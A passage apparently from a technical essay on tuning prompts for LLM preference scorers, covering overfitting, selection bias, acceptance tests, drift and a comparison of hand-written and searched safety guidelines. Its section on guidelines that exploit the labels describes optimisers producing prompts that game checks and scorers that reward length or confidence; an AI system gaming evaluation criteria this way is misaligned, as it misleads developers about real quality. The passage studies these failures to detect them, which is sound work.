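| Hand-written: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | −26.9 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 64.4 |
| Search for accuracy: a long definition of hate speech | −83.3 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 95.3 |
| Search for the bound: "Is this hate speech?" | −17.4 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 46.8 |

The search that optimized accuracy found a prompt with half the training error of the hand-written one but nearly the same test error. The search that optimized the bound found a shorter prompt with the lowest test error of the three, although the confidence intervals overlap. The bound is nearly worthless as a guarantee, since random guessing would have an error of 50%. It may be more useful as a penalty that discourages long, peculiar prompts.

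Under the simple formula, the bound on the gap grows with the prompt's length. On 500 pairs with δ = 0.05, the shortest prompt in the table could have a gap of up to 14 points and the long definition up to 29. Two guidelines of 20 words each might have a log-probability of about −100, which gives a bound of 32 points. The counting bound of 9 points is much tighter, but it holds only if the proposer hasn't seen the scoring pairs.

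*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses a similar idea as an experimental test. One AI agent searches for a good solution to a data science problem with access to a validation set, and a second agent has to reproduce the result from a short prompt and the training data. A gain that depends on quirks of the validation set shouldn't fit into the short prompt, so the second agent shouldn't be able to reproduce it. A developer could test a searched prompt in a similar way by having a model condense it to a sentence or two and checking how much of the tuning gain remains. Condensing may also remove useful detail, so a smaller gain would suggest overfitting but not prove it.

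### Gaps that researchers have measured

RFDPO, Mitra and Mahmud's prompt optimiser, shows its proposer every item that the last edit fixed or broke, including validation items. In 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation data, three got worse on test data.

The average difference of 2.7 points is weak evidence of overfitting, because its standard error across the 17 runs is about 2 points. In six of the runs, the test gain was larger than the validation gain. Eight runs returned the prompt from the last round instead of the one with the best validation score, which should reduce selection bias.

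A separate experiment shows much more clearly what happens when the proposer reads the items used to score its prompt. The task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The search raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% when the 64 test items were held out, and to 95.3% when Mitra and Mahmud gave the proposer those items as feedback. This was a single run of an earlier version of the method, but 14 extra correct answers out of 64 are unlikely to be due to chance.

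A prompt can overfit without repeating the items word for word. In the main runs, Mitra and Mahmud told the proposer not to reuse any scenario it had seen. Of the 19 prompts, 16 shared no eight-word sequence with the data, and the other three shared only generic phrases. Even so, one hearsay prompt, a detailed legal procedure that looks general, gained 20 points on validation data but only 2 on test data.

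Mitra and Mahmud also report churn, the number of items whose result changed in either direction. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's results changed on 54 of 393 test items, for a net gain of eight items with a standard error of about seven. Part of the churn may come from the model's own variability, although rerunning an unchanged prompt on another benchmark changed only one of 42 results.

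Hu and Tang found larger gaps in GEPA. They gave it 16 validation items and measured the real gain on 600 others.

| Start of the search | Task | Gain on validation items | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple seed | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Simple seed | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA's own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA's own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by no more than about 4 points. These figures concern GEPA's internal scores. Agrawal and colleagues reported their published gains on separate test sets, so those gains aren't affected by the same error.

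The quality of the starting prompt affects how much of a measured gain is luck. A weak starting prompt leaves room for a large real gain, so a few points of luck matter little. For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose weak starting prompts, such as "Refuse to answer" for the privacy benchmark PUPA. Their method, ESPO, raised average test accuracy on seven benchmarks from 31.1% to 74.7%. With competent starting prompts, it raised accuracy from 62.6% to 75.9%. The final prompts were about equally good, but the gain fell from 44 points to 13. A developer who already has decent hand-written guidelines should expect a gain closer to the smaller one, and luck will make up a larger share of the gain she measures.

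Some tasks are too easy for overfitting to show. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) tests ways of choosing the worked examples in a prompt. In a stress test with made-up labels, the methods that reused more validation examples had inflated validation accuracy and did badly on held-out data. On an easier task, every method scored 100% on both the validation and held-out data.

Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports a worse failure. Given 30 multi-step arithmetic problems for training, a reimplementation of GEPA produced prompts that averaged 34.0% on 50 test problems, while the seed prompt scored 62.4%. Singh attributes this to overfitting. But an overfitted prompt should do very well on its training data, and in the one run with published training scores, GEPA's prompt got only 40.0% of the training problems right, compared with 33.3% for the seed.

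The seed's results are also odd. If its true accuracy were 62.4%, it would score as low as 33.3% on a random sample of 30 problems only about once in a thousand times. The training problems were probably harder, or the code scored them differently. Comparing the searched prompt with the seed on held-out data is still worthwhile, because it would have prevented the 28-point loss whatever the cause.

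### Separate pairs for writing and scoring

The developer in the earlier example could show 200 of her 700 tuning pairs to the proposer and use the other 500 only for scoring. If the proposer receives no scores from those 500, the counting bound of 9 points applies again, even though the proposer reads real examples. Scoring on 500 pairs instead of 700 raises the average luck of the best of 16 prompts only slightly, from 1.8 to 2.2 points.

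This split stops the proposer from writing guidelines for the scoring pairs, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Hu and Tang took the proposer's examples from a separate pool, and with 16 selection items the final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a search with 24 validation tasks. On 500 test tasks about other topics, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. The paper attributes the difference to selection on a small, noisy sample.

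More scoring pairs reduce the bias and sometimes lead to a better prompt. When Hu and Tang went from 16 to 256 selection items, the real gain on TREC rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. The extra items made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no search gained much. GEPA didn't benefit either, at least partly because validating each prompt on more items left less of its budget for trying new prompts. That trade-off matters less for preference pairs, since each verdict takes little compute.

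### Stricter acceptance

Requiring each new guideline to improve accuracy by a minimum margin makes it harder for one that scored well by chance to enter the prompt. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions, uses a similar margin on a public leaderboard. It releases a new score only when a submission is significantly better than the previous best, so competitors learn little from small changes in their scores. The equivalent in prompt search is to accept a guideline only if it clears the margin, and to tell the proposer only whether it did.

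Accepting fewer guidelines also tightens the counting bound. If a search runs for 30 rounds of five candidates and can accept one in every round, the bound on 500 pairs is 24 points. If the developer limits the search beforehand to at most three acceptances, about 519,000 prompts are possible and the bound is 13 points. The number of acceptances therefore matters more than the length of the search.

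Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turn this kind of counting into an acceptance test called REUSE. It divides a total error probability of, say, 5% among all the comparisons that the search could ever make. A candidate passes only if its fixes outnumber its breaks by enough to meet its share of that error probability. They tested the rule on a search that adjusted a program for classifying forest land, with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, scored on 2,000 examples. They counted an acceptance as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 other examples.

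| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if it is an improvement | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| McNemar test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided equally among all planned tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE prevented every false acceptance but didn't produce a better final program than the greedy rule. For a searched prompt, fewer acceptances would at least mean fewer useless sentences. The test also needs a lot of data. In the first round of the worked run, REUSE would require a p-value below 0.0025. The first guideline's p-value was 0.026, so REUSE would reject it and return the seed prompt unchanged.

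Strict acceptance rules can do more harm than good when the selection set is small. Hu and Tang found that with 16 items, using a McNemar test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, compared with greedy acceptance. They also tried choosing a winner on half of the items and confirming it on the other half. This scored 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference within the noise. Wang and colleagues had better results with a stricter rule for agents' skill documents, but most of their improvement came without the significance test.

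Even a large gain on the selection data may not carry over to held-out data. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares validation gains with the size that selection noise alone would produce. A gain of 1.3 points was below that level and disappeared on test data, while a gain of 6.0 points was above it and remained at 4.4 points on test data. But in another search, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, the only accepted edit out of 20 raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776 and lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points. That edit would have been accepted even if the search had required gains to exceed a sensible margin.

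### Resampling and shorter prompts

ESPO tries to reduce selection bias without any extra labels. It draws 20 random samples, with replacement, from its 30 validation examples and finds the best prompt on each. It then selects the prompt that wins most often, choosing the shorter one if there is a tie.

Resampling can't remove luck that is already in the 30 examples. If one prompt gets 27 right and another 24 only because the first was lucky on three of them, the first will also score higher in most of the resamples. Resampling can help when prompts are nearly tied, though some of the benefit there may come from the preference for shorter prompts. Liu and colleagues argue that the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of resamples, but this treats the resamples as independent evidence about which prompt is truly best, when they all come from the same 30 examples.

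The experimental evidence for resampling is modest. Adding resampling to GEPA raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks from 70.9% to 72.5% in single runs. The full method scored 74.8% on classifying the sentiment of tweets. Liu and colleagues give two different scores for the version without resampling, 70.6% and 73.8%, so the benefit there was between 1 and 4 points, and the margin of error on 500 test examples is nearly 4 points.

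Shortening the prompt seems to have little effect by itself. When Liu and colleagues limited how much GEPA's prompts could grow, the prompts became 38% shorter and average accuracy went from 70.91% to 71.00%, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 4.2 points. Shorter prompts look better in the hate speech results of Madras and colleagues and in the deep-research search, where the last two candidates were longer than the earlier ones and did worse on validation. But in both cases the prompts also differed in ways other than length. When two prompts score about the same, the better reasons to prefer the shorter one are that it is cheaper to run and easier for a person to check.

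### One final test

A developer can estimate the real gain by scoring both the seed prompt and the searched prompt once on pairs not used in the search. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 fresh items, at a tenth of the cost of a search with 16 selection items. This check removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many gains, so they suggest using a few hundred items to measure gains of a few points.

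The developer held out 300 pairs, and the two prompts disagree on 15% of them, so the measured gain has a standard error of 2.2 points. A gain of 6 points would be convincing, but a gain of 2 could be chance. If she has hand-written guidelines, she should score them on the same pairs, because the seed prompt is usually easy to beat.

The test is unbiased only if she accepts its result. Suppose she is disappointed, changes the proposer's instructions, searches again, and repeats this until she has tested ten prompts on the same 300 pairs. If all ten are equally good, the best will look 2.4 points better on those pairs than it really is. She has then used the pairs for tuning and needs new labels for an unbiased estimate.

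## New domains, drift and prompts that exploit the metric

The developer's 300 held-out pairs correct for selection bias, but they come from the same domain, period and annotators as her tuning pairs. A searched prompt can do well on them and still fail on requests from another domain or on those users send a year later. It can also do well by favouring an irrelevant feature, such as length, that tends to correlate with the chosen answer in both sets.

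### Prompts that suit only one kind of data

*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines distributional overfitting using prompt p's average error on the training data, L(p), and its average error on data from a different distribution, L′(p). A search overfits in this sense when it lowers L(p) and widens the gap L′(p) − L(p).

By this definition, a prompt can overfit and still improve accuracy in every domain. Suppose the seed prompt gets 60% of safety pairs and 58% of chat pairs right, and the searched prompt gets 68% and 61%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 7, but the scorer is better in both domains. Whether the searched prompt beats the seed in the new domain matters more to a developer than the size of the gap.

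Fu and colleagues searched for prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested the prompts on versions with five and seven. In one type of puzzle, the model works out the order of the objects from clues, and in the other it tracks them through a series of swaps. The table covers two of the search methods. TextGrad rewrites the prompt in response to a model's criticism, and TextReg adds controls on the rewriting. The accuracies are for puzzles with seven objects, averaged over both types and two small models.

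| Step | TextGrad: tokens in prompt | TextGrad: accuracy | TextReg: tokens in prompt | TextReg: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | 41 | 42.0 | 41 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 246 | 43.0 | 135 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 264 | 42.3 | 139 | 48.6 |
| 9 | 289 | 43.2 | 152 | 48.1 |
| 12 | 351 | 39.8 | 160 | 47.0 |

TextGrad's final prompts were more than eight times as long as the seed prompt and scored 2.2 points below it on seven-object puzzles. A test on new three-object puzzles would not have shown this loss, because TextGrad's prompts beat the seed there, by 92.2% to 91.0% on ordering and 89.8% to 84.5% on swaps. However, the three-object scores come from the model used during the search and the seven-object scores from two other models, so the change of model may explain part of the loss.

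TextReg tries to keep rules that apply to few inputs out of the prompt. In a task about counting objects, a narrow rule might be to count tomatoes as vegetables, and a broad one to list every item before counting. A model classifies each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and TextReg keeps only the general rules. If a rewrite makes the prompt more than 20% longer, or a model judges that the prompt has become narrower, TextReg adds an instruction to compress or generalise the prompt at the next rewrite.

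Averaged over four models, TextReg's prompts scored 5.4 to 9.0 points higher than TextGrad's on the larger puzzles and about two points lower on the three-object ones. But TextReg made about twice as many calls to the model that writes the prompts. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number of calls, by generating eight rewrites at each step and picking one, TextReg's lead shrank to between 0.5 and 5.4 points. About two thirds of its advantage seems to come from the extra computation. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, TextReg led by only 1.0 to 2.2 points even when TextGrad didn't get the extra calls, so narrow prompts may do less harm to stronger models. However, this model was already close to 100% on the swap puzzles, which left little room for a lead.

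Moving a scorer from safety to ordinary chat is a bigger change than going from three-object puzzles to seven-object ones. The larger puzzles need the same method, but the move to chat changes what makes one answer better than another. For example, the instruction "Prefer the answer that suggests a lawful alternative" is relevant to many requests in a safety dataset and to hardly any about cooking.

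### Safety guidelines applied to every request

In the training runs mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues applied guidelines outside their intended domain, to general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset. The guidelines were hand-written, so the results are about domain mismatch, not automatic search. The table adds raw win rates and answer lengths to the corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the trained models' answers with a reference model's.

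| Guidelines given to the scorer | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 40.1 | 2,008 |
| Safety, for every request | 30.0 | 44.7 | 2,850 |
| Code and mathematics, for every request | 36.0 | 33.1 | 1,853 |
| Chosen by the request's domain | 40.7 | 46.1 | 2,229 |

Using safety guidelines for every request lowered the corrected win rate by 9.9 points but raised the raw win rate by 4.6. A developer who looked only at the raw win rate, or only at ArenaHard, where the win rate also rose, would have concluded that the guidelines helped. Whether the model got worse at chat depends on how far one trusts the correction, since some of the extra text may have been useful. The code guidelines are clearer evidence of a mismatch, because they lowered both win rates and the ArenaHard score while making the answers only slightly shorter.

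Xu and colleagues chose guidelines by domain with a router, a Mixtral 8x7B model that assigns each request to chat, code and mathematics, or safety. Chat requests get no guidelines. Routing gave the best result on both AlpacaEval measures, but the corrected win rate was less than a point higher than with no guidelines. Routing helped more with a weaker scorer, which compared an instruction-tuned model with its base model, raising the corrected win rate from 23.3% to 27.5% and the ArenaHard win rate from 23.5% to 30.4%.

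Pairwise accuracy alone would not have been a reason to use routing. On RewardBench, the hard-chat prompt scored 83.5 when used for every pair, while perfect routing between chat, code and safety scored 83.4. The actual router scored 82.6 because it made some mistakes. Such mistakes could matter a good deal for safety. If a user asks for a script that forwards a flatmate's messages, the router might well select the code guidelines, which contain nothing about spying.

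A developer who plans to use her safety prompt behind a router should therefore test it on the pairs the router sends to it. If she plans to use it for everything, she also needs pairs from other domains. The safety prompt that Xu and colleagues found by search scored below its seed on hard chat and reasoning. If two prompts give different verdicts on 15% of 200 pairs from a domain, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 2.7 points, which is small enough to detect a loss of six points but not a loss of two.

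### When the requests change

A scorer can become less accurate over time even if it stays in one domain. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human evaluation policy as the cases it evaluates change. A safety scorer could drift because users start asking about a new kind of tracking device, or because the company changes its policy on such questions.

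PromptOps retunes a judge's prompt repeatedly as new human ratings arrive. One of its optimisers, Rubric Synthesis, changes only the scoring rubric:

1. Give a strong model the current rubric and a limited number of recent cases with their human ratings.
2. Have it write 12 candidate rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one.
3. Score the 12 resulting prompts and the current prompt on the same small batch of cases.
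4. Keep the prompt with the best score.

As in greedy acceptance, a candidate has to beat the current prompt. But Rubric Synthesis rescores the current prompt each time, so that prompt can't keep its place because of a lucky score from an earlier round. The batches are tiny, though, and the small version of the method chooses among 13 prompts using five cases, so luck must play a large part.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested this on streams of 500 turns from conversations with a shopping chatbot. Each turn had human ratings from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They measured the judge's error as the average distance between its score and the human one. They retuned the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, and the distribution of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. The table shows the median percentage reduction in error compared with a static prompt, over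 three streams of one type, called Low-First. A negative figure means the static prompt did better.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after it | After one retuning | After two retunings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis (small) | 54.3 | −8.4 | −3.9 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA followed by a search for worked examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
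| Gemma 4, Rubric Synthesis (small) | 52.4 | 0.7 | 33.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 4, search for worked examples only | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

With the small version and the GPT judge, a prompt that had more than halved the error became slightly worse than an untuned prompt after the shift. It regained a clear advantage only after two retunings, and that advantage was smaller than before the shift. Prompts with worked examples lost less at the shift, but on the Gemma judge they had also gained less beforehand.

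The reversal is partly due to the static prompt doing better on the new cases, where the published figures imply that its error fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 points. But the retuned prompt's error also rose, from 0.38 to 0.67.

Results on the other streams varied widely. On Split streams, the medium version's error with the GPT judge was 77.7% higher than the static prompt's just after the shift, and more than twice as high after one retuning. On Easy streams, all six methods tested with the GPT judge increased their advantage after the shift. Whether a tuned prompt does worse after a shift therefore depends on the direction in which the data changes.

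Kleinkop and colleagues write that the losses are consistent with specialisation to the earlier feedback, but that their experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. The choice of scoring cases may also have contributed. By default, the optimiser writes candidates from the cases since the last retuning and scores them on cases from the previous interval. At turn 265, it therefore scored candidates on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. This could explain why the first retuning helped the GPT judge so little, although it worked better for Gemma. A developer who retunes a scorer should include recent pairs in both the set that the proposer reads and the set used to pick the winner.

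Retuning sooner also helped. When the optimiser ran each time the average error over the latest 20 cases reached 0.4, the medium version's overall error with the GPT judge was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. A less sensitive trigger, which required an average error of 0.6 over the latest 50 cases, gave an overall error of 0.56. But these experiments supplied an accurate human rating for every case as soon as the judge had scored it, which is rarely possible in practice.

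The study measured errors in scores rather than verdicts on pairs, but the same monitoring would work for a preference scorer. With fifty newly labelled pairs a month, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 5.7 points, so only a large drop would be visible. Measuring the seed prompt's accuracy on the same pairs requires no further labels, and over several months it would show whether the searched prompt is still more accurate.

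### Guidelines that exploit the labels

A searched prompt can also raise its score by gaming the evaluation criteria, which *PrefPO* calls prompt hacking. Such prompts typically add restrictions that the task doesn't require. For a task that required at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's optimised prompt specified exactly 65. The larger number makes answers more likely to pass the check, but users get more text than they asked for. Other prompts banned words that the task allowed.

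The paper introduces PrefPO, a method that has a model compare the outputs of two prompts against written criteria and then rewrites the prompt that lost. On 148 tasks with checkable requirements, a judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for hacking and 37% of PrefPO's. With an added instruction to make only minimal changes, PrefPO's rate was 31%. Fewer of that version's prompts passed the check in all 20 runs (75.7%, compared with 82.4% for ordinary PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad), although the confidence intervals overlap.

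The judge, GPT-4.1, classified each prompt three times, and the majority verdict counted. No human checked its verdicts. GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that asked for startup ideas for developing regions and specified an answer in English. Under the judge's instructions, a single unnecessary restriction is enough for a prompt to fail. TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals and PrefPO's 4.7 times, so TextGrad's had much more text in which such a restriction could appear. The difference between the methods is probably real, but 86% is a poor estimate of how many prompts would cause trouble in use.

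More test outputs would not expose the 65-sentence prompt, because they would pass the same check. A guideline for judging preference pairs could similarly exploit length. "Prefer the answer that covers the subject most thoroughly" could raise accuracy on both the tuning pairs and the held-out pairs if the chosen answer is usually the longer one. Model judges may already favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compares models' answers to medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, though some longer answers may deserve a better rank.

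The easiest check is to read the prompt. For each guideline, the developer can ask whether the annotators would accept it as a reason, and whether a bad answer could satisfy it just by being longer. The guideline about thoroughness fails both tests on the flatmate pair, where the more thorough answer is the one with the spying instructions. A guideline such as "Prefer the answer that considers the user's feelings and circumstances" sounds reasonable but may still favour long answers, so she should also read the pairs on which the guideline changed the verdict. In the earlier worked run, the first guideline changed the verdict on 27 pairs, which would take perhaps an hour to read.

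The earlier check, which splits the score by whether the chosen answer is longer, also gives a measure of length bias, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines as the difference between the two accuracies. In the earlier invented example, this difference rose from 26 points to 52. Weighting the two groups of pairs equally would shrink the guideline's gain from 5 points to 1.3. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses the same kind of split to balance its reward-model training pairs.

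A more direct test uses pairs whose two answers are close in length, say within 10%. A guideline that helps only by rewarding length should lose its gain on these pairs, while one about secret monitoring should keep most of it. If only 60 of the 300 test pairs qualify and 15% of verdicts change, the gain has a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to be useful. With 600 matched pairs, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. A dataset the size of PKU-SafeRLHF probably contains that many whose requests don't appear in the tuning set.

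The developer can also include pairs in which the longer response is worse. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) builds such pairs by matching a short correct answer with a long chain of reasoning that reaches a wrong one. In safety data, the equivalent is a brief refusal paired with detailed harmful instructions. She would also need pairs in which the longer response is better, such as a full explanation of how to find a tracker paired with a one-line refusal. Otherwise, a guideline that simply favours short answers would pass.

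If a guideline rewards length, deleting it is probably safer than adding one that tells the scorer to ignore length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Confidence and accuracy didn't change when they trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes, and training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence.

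Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. The difference appears only in the answers a model gives after optimisation against the corrected reward. Even length-matched pairs can't rule out a replacement bias, since a scorer might pass that test but favour a confident tone instead of length.

They recommend testing a correction with at least two models, on answers selected or produced by optimisation, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To test a new guideline, a developer could have the scorer pick the best of 32 answers to each of a few hundred requests, with and without the guideline, and compare the winners on those measures. This requires no human labels. If the safety guidelines of Xu and colleagues made their scorer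 favour long answers, this comparison would have shown it before they trained a model.

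## A direct comparison on safety guidelines

Xu and colleagues wrote one safety-guideline prompt by hand and found another by greedy search. Both prompts begin with the same seed. The search used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its proposer and took its tuning pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested both prompts on RewardBench with the same density-ratio reward.

The hand-written prompt did clearly better on safety, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the two prompts perform comparably. But they chose the hand-written prompt by its RewardBench scores, so the comparison was uneven.

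### The two prompts

The final hand-written prompt tells the assistant to follow four guidelines:

1. Answer questions that ask for facts, constructive advice or help with personal growth.
2. Recognise jokes, puns and fictional settings, and reply playfully.
3. Refuse, politely but firmly, when a question promotes harm, crime or unethical behaviour.
4. Respond to sensitive topics with empathy, and offer general advice or suggest professional help.

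Xu and colleagues also tried a fifth guideline, which was to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous or possibly problematic. They dropped it after it lowered the scores.

The searched prompt has the two guidelines described earlier, one against spreading hate, violence and stereotypes and one in favour of respectful, evidence-based dialogue. The second is a 59-word sentence that also tells the assistant to rephrase or redirect questions that may be misinformed, sensational or divisive.

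The hand-written prompt covers both when to help and when to refuse. The searched prompt doesn't mention crime and has no instruction to answer harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. On the flatmate pair, the third hand-written guideline clearly favours the refusal, while the searched prompt favours it only loosely, through a phrase about potential harm to individuals.

### The scores

| Prompt | Safety | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning |
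|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 77.2 | 92.2 | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| Seed | 83.5 | 80.1 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 87.8 |
| Seed and guideline 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 93.8 | 56.8 | 81.2 |
| Seed and guidelines 1–2 | 89.3 | 81.1 | 94.7 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| Seed and guidelines 1–3 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 93.0 | 60.1 | 82.4 |
| Seed and guidelines 1–4 (final) | 91.6 | 79.9 | 91.1 | 59.2 | 77.6 |
| Seed and guidelines 1–5 | 87.8 | 77.0 | 89.4 | 55.9 | 74.9 |
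| Searched | 87.6 | 78.3 | 91.9 | 53.7 | 80.0 |
| Final hand-written, with worked examples | 91.0 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 61.8 | 87.7 |
| Searched, with worked examples | 89.8 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

The searched prompt gained 4.1 points on Safety over the seed, and the final hand-written prompt gained 8.1. On Reasoning, they lost 7.8 and 10.2 points, respectively. The searched prompt lost 7.1 points on hard chat, while the hand-written one lost only 1.6.

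The searched prompt's published overall score is 1.8 points below the seed's, but the true loss is probably 2.5 points. Xu and colleagues define the overall score as the average of the four domain scores, and the seed's average is 80.8, not the published 80.1. Two other rows have smaller errors of the same kind. The four domain scores average 81.4 for the first three guidelines and 82.2 for the final hand-written prompt with examples.

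Both searched guidelines tell the assistant to rephrase or redirect questions, which may explain part of the loss on hard chat. In about half of the 456 pairs in that section of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the rejected answer responds well to a slightly different request, and the guidelines could make such an answer look more acceptable. But redirecting can't explain the whole loss, because the first hand-written guideline doesn't mention it and still lowered the hard chat score by 4 points.

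### Which guidelines made the difference

The second hand-written guideline, about jokes and fiction, raised the Safety score by 5.4 points, more than any other. The third, the only one about refusing harmful requests, added just 0.9 points. The content of the Safety section helps explain this difference. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of the density-ratio reward with no prompt, as Lambert and colleagues measured it.

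| Requests | Pairs | Better answer | Accuracy with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | 86.0 |
| Offensive | 100 | Refusal | 88.0 |
| Harmful, from the XSTest dataset | 154 | Refusal | 82.5 |
| Harmful, from the Do-Not-Answer dataset | 136 | Refusal | 73.5 |
| Harmless but with alarming words, from XSTest | 250 | Helpful answer | 83.6 |

In a third of the pairs, the preferred response answers a harmless question that contains a trigger word, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A guideline about puns and games fits those questions well, but it probably also helped on other pairs. The gain of 5.4 points is about 40 pairs, and with no prompt the scorer got only 41 of the harmless questions wrong. Unless the guideline corrected nearly all of those, some of the gain came from pairs where refusing was right.

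Xu and colleagues suggest that the fifth guideline lowered the scores because too many rules overload the prompt. The guideline itself may also have been a bad fit. The better answer in a Safety pair either refuses or helps, and an instruction to ask for clarification gives no reason to prefer either. They added the guidelines in only one order, so the results can't separate the two explanations. If the Safety score stayed low when the fifth guideline was kept and one of the others was removed, the number of rules would not be the problem.

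For the same reason, the third guideline may be more useful than its 0.9-point gain suggests. It was added to a prompt that already scored 89.3, and it might have raised the score much more if it had been added first.

### Whether the two prompts are comparable

The Safety section has 740 pairs. The final hand-written prompt got about 678 right and the searched prompt about 648, a gap of 4.0 percentage points. If the two prompts lead to different verdicts on 15% of pairs, the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval from 1.2 to 6.8.

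Xu and colleagues don't report how often the two prompts' verdicts differed, but the error counts limit how often they could have. When the prompts disagree on a pair, one of them must be wrong, and they made only about 62 and 92 errors, so they can disagree on at most about 154 pairs, or 21%. Even at that limit, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so calling the searched prompt "comparable" on Safety is too generous.

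The search's gain of 4.1 points over its seed is the best evidence in the experiment that it found something useful. By the same calculation, the gain is nearly three standard errors if 15% of verdicts changed. The search never used RewardBench, so selection bias did not inflate the gain, and the requests come from different datasets than the tuning pairs. The resulting score of 87.6 is slightly higher than the 86.7 GPT-4-turbo scored as an LLM judge and the 87.0 scored by a reward model trained from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

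None of these intervals includes the variation between searches. Xu and colleagues report one prompt found by search, and another run with different candidates could have produced a prompt that scored several points higher or lower.

### What the worked examples change

With worked examples added, the Safety gap shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.2. That is less than one standard error if 15% of verdicts differ, so the two prompts are hard to tell apart in this setting. The overall score gap is 0.7 points as published and 0.4 after correcting the average.

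Each example consists of a request, a good answer, a bad answer and an explanation of the difference. The user's actual request follows the examples, then a label that introduces a good answer, and then the answer being scored. The examples lowered the hand-written prompt's Safety score by only 0.6 points and restored 10.1 points on Reasoning. They raised the searched prompt's scores in three domains, by 2.2 points on Safety, 6.6 on hard chat and 6.9 on Reasoning.

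But Xu and colleagues wrote the examples themselves, so the searched prompt with examples is partly hand-written. Some of its recovery may come from people supplying what the search missed. The choice of example also matters about as much as the choice of guidelines. They tried three safety examples, and the Safety score ranged from 89.7 to 91.1, though they acknowledge that the differences could be noise or overfitting to a small benchmark.

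Safety guidelines, whether hand-written or found by search, may add little once a prompt has examples. The code and mathematics prompt does nearly as well on Safety as the hand-written safety prompt, and it also matches the searched prompt with examples (89.9 against 89.8). One prompt with an example meant for hard chat reached 91.9, higher than any of the safety prompts, although luck probably raised that score somewhat, since the example was the best of 17 tested.

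### The people could see the test

Xu and colleagues correctly call RewardBench a held-out evaluation for the searched prompt, but it was not held out for the hand-written prompt. They scored successive versions of that prompt on RewardBench, dropped the fifth guideline because the scores fell, and picked the version with four guidelines.

Luck in picking the best of five versions can't explain the whole gap. For 740 pairs with 15% disagreement, the selection bias formula given earlier gives an overestimate of only 1.2 points for the best of five equally good prompts. The bias is probably smaller here because the versions were not equally good.

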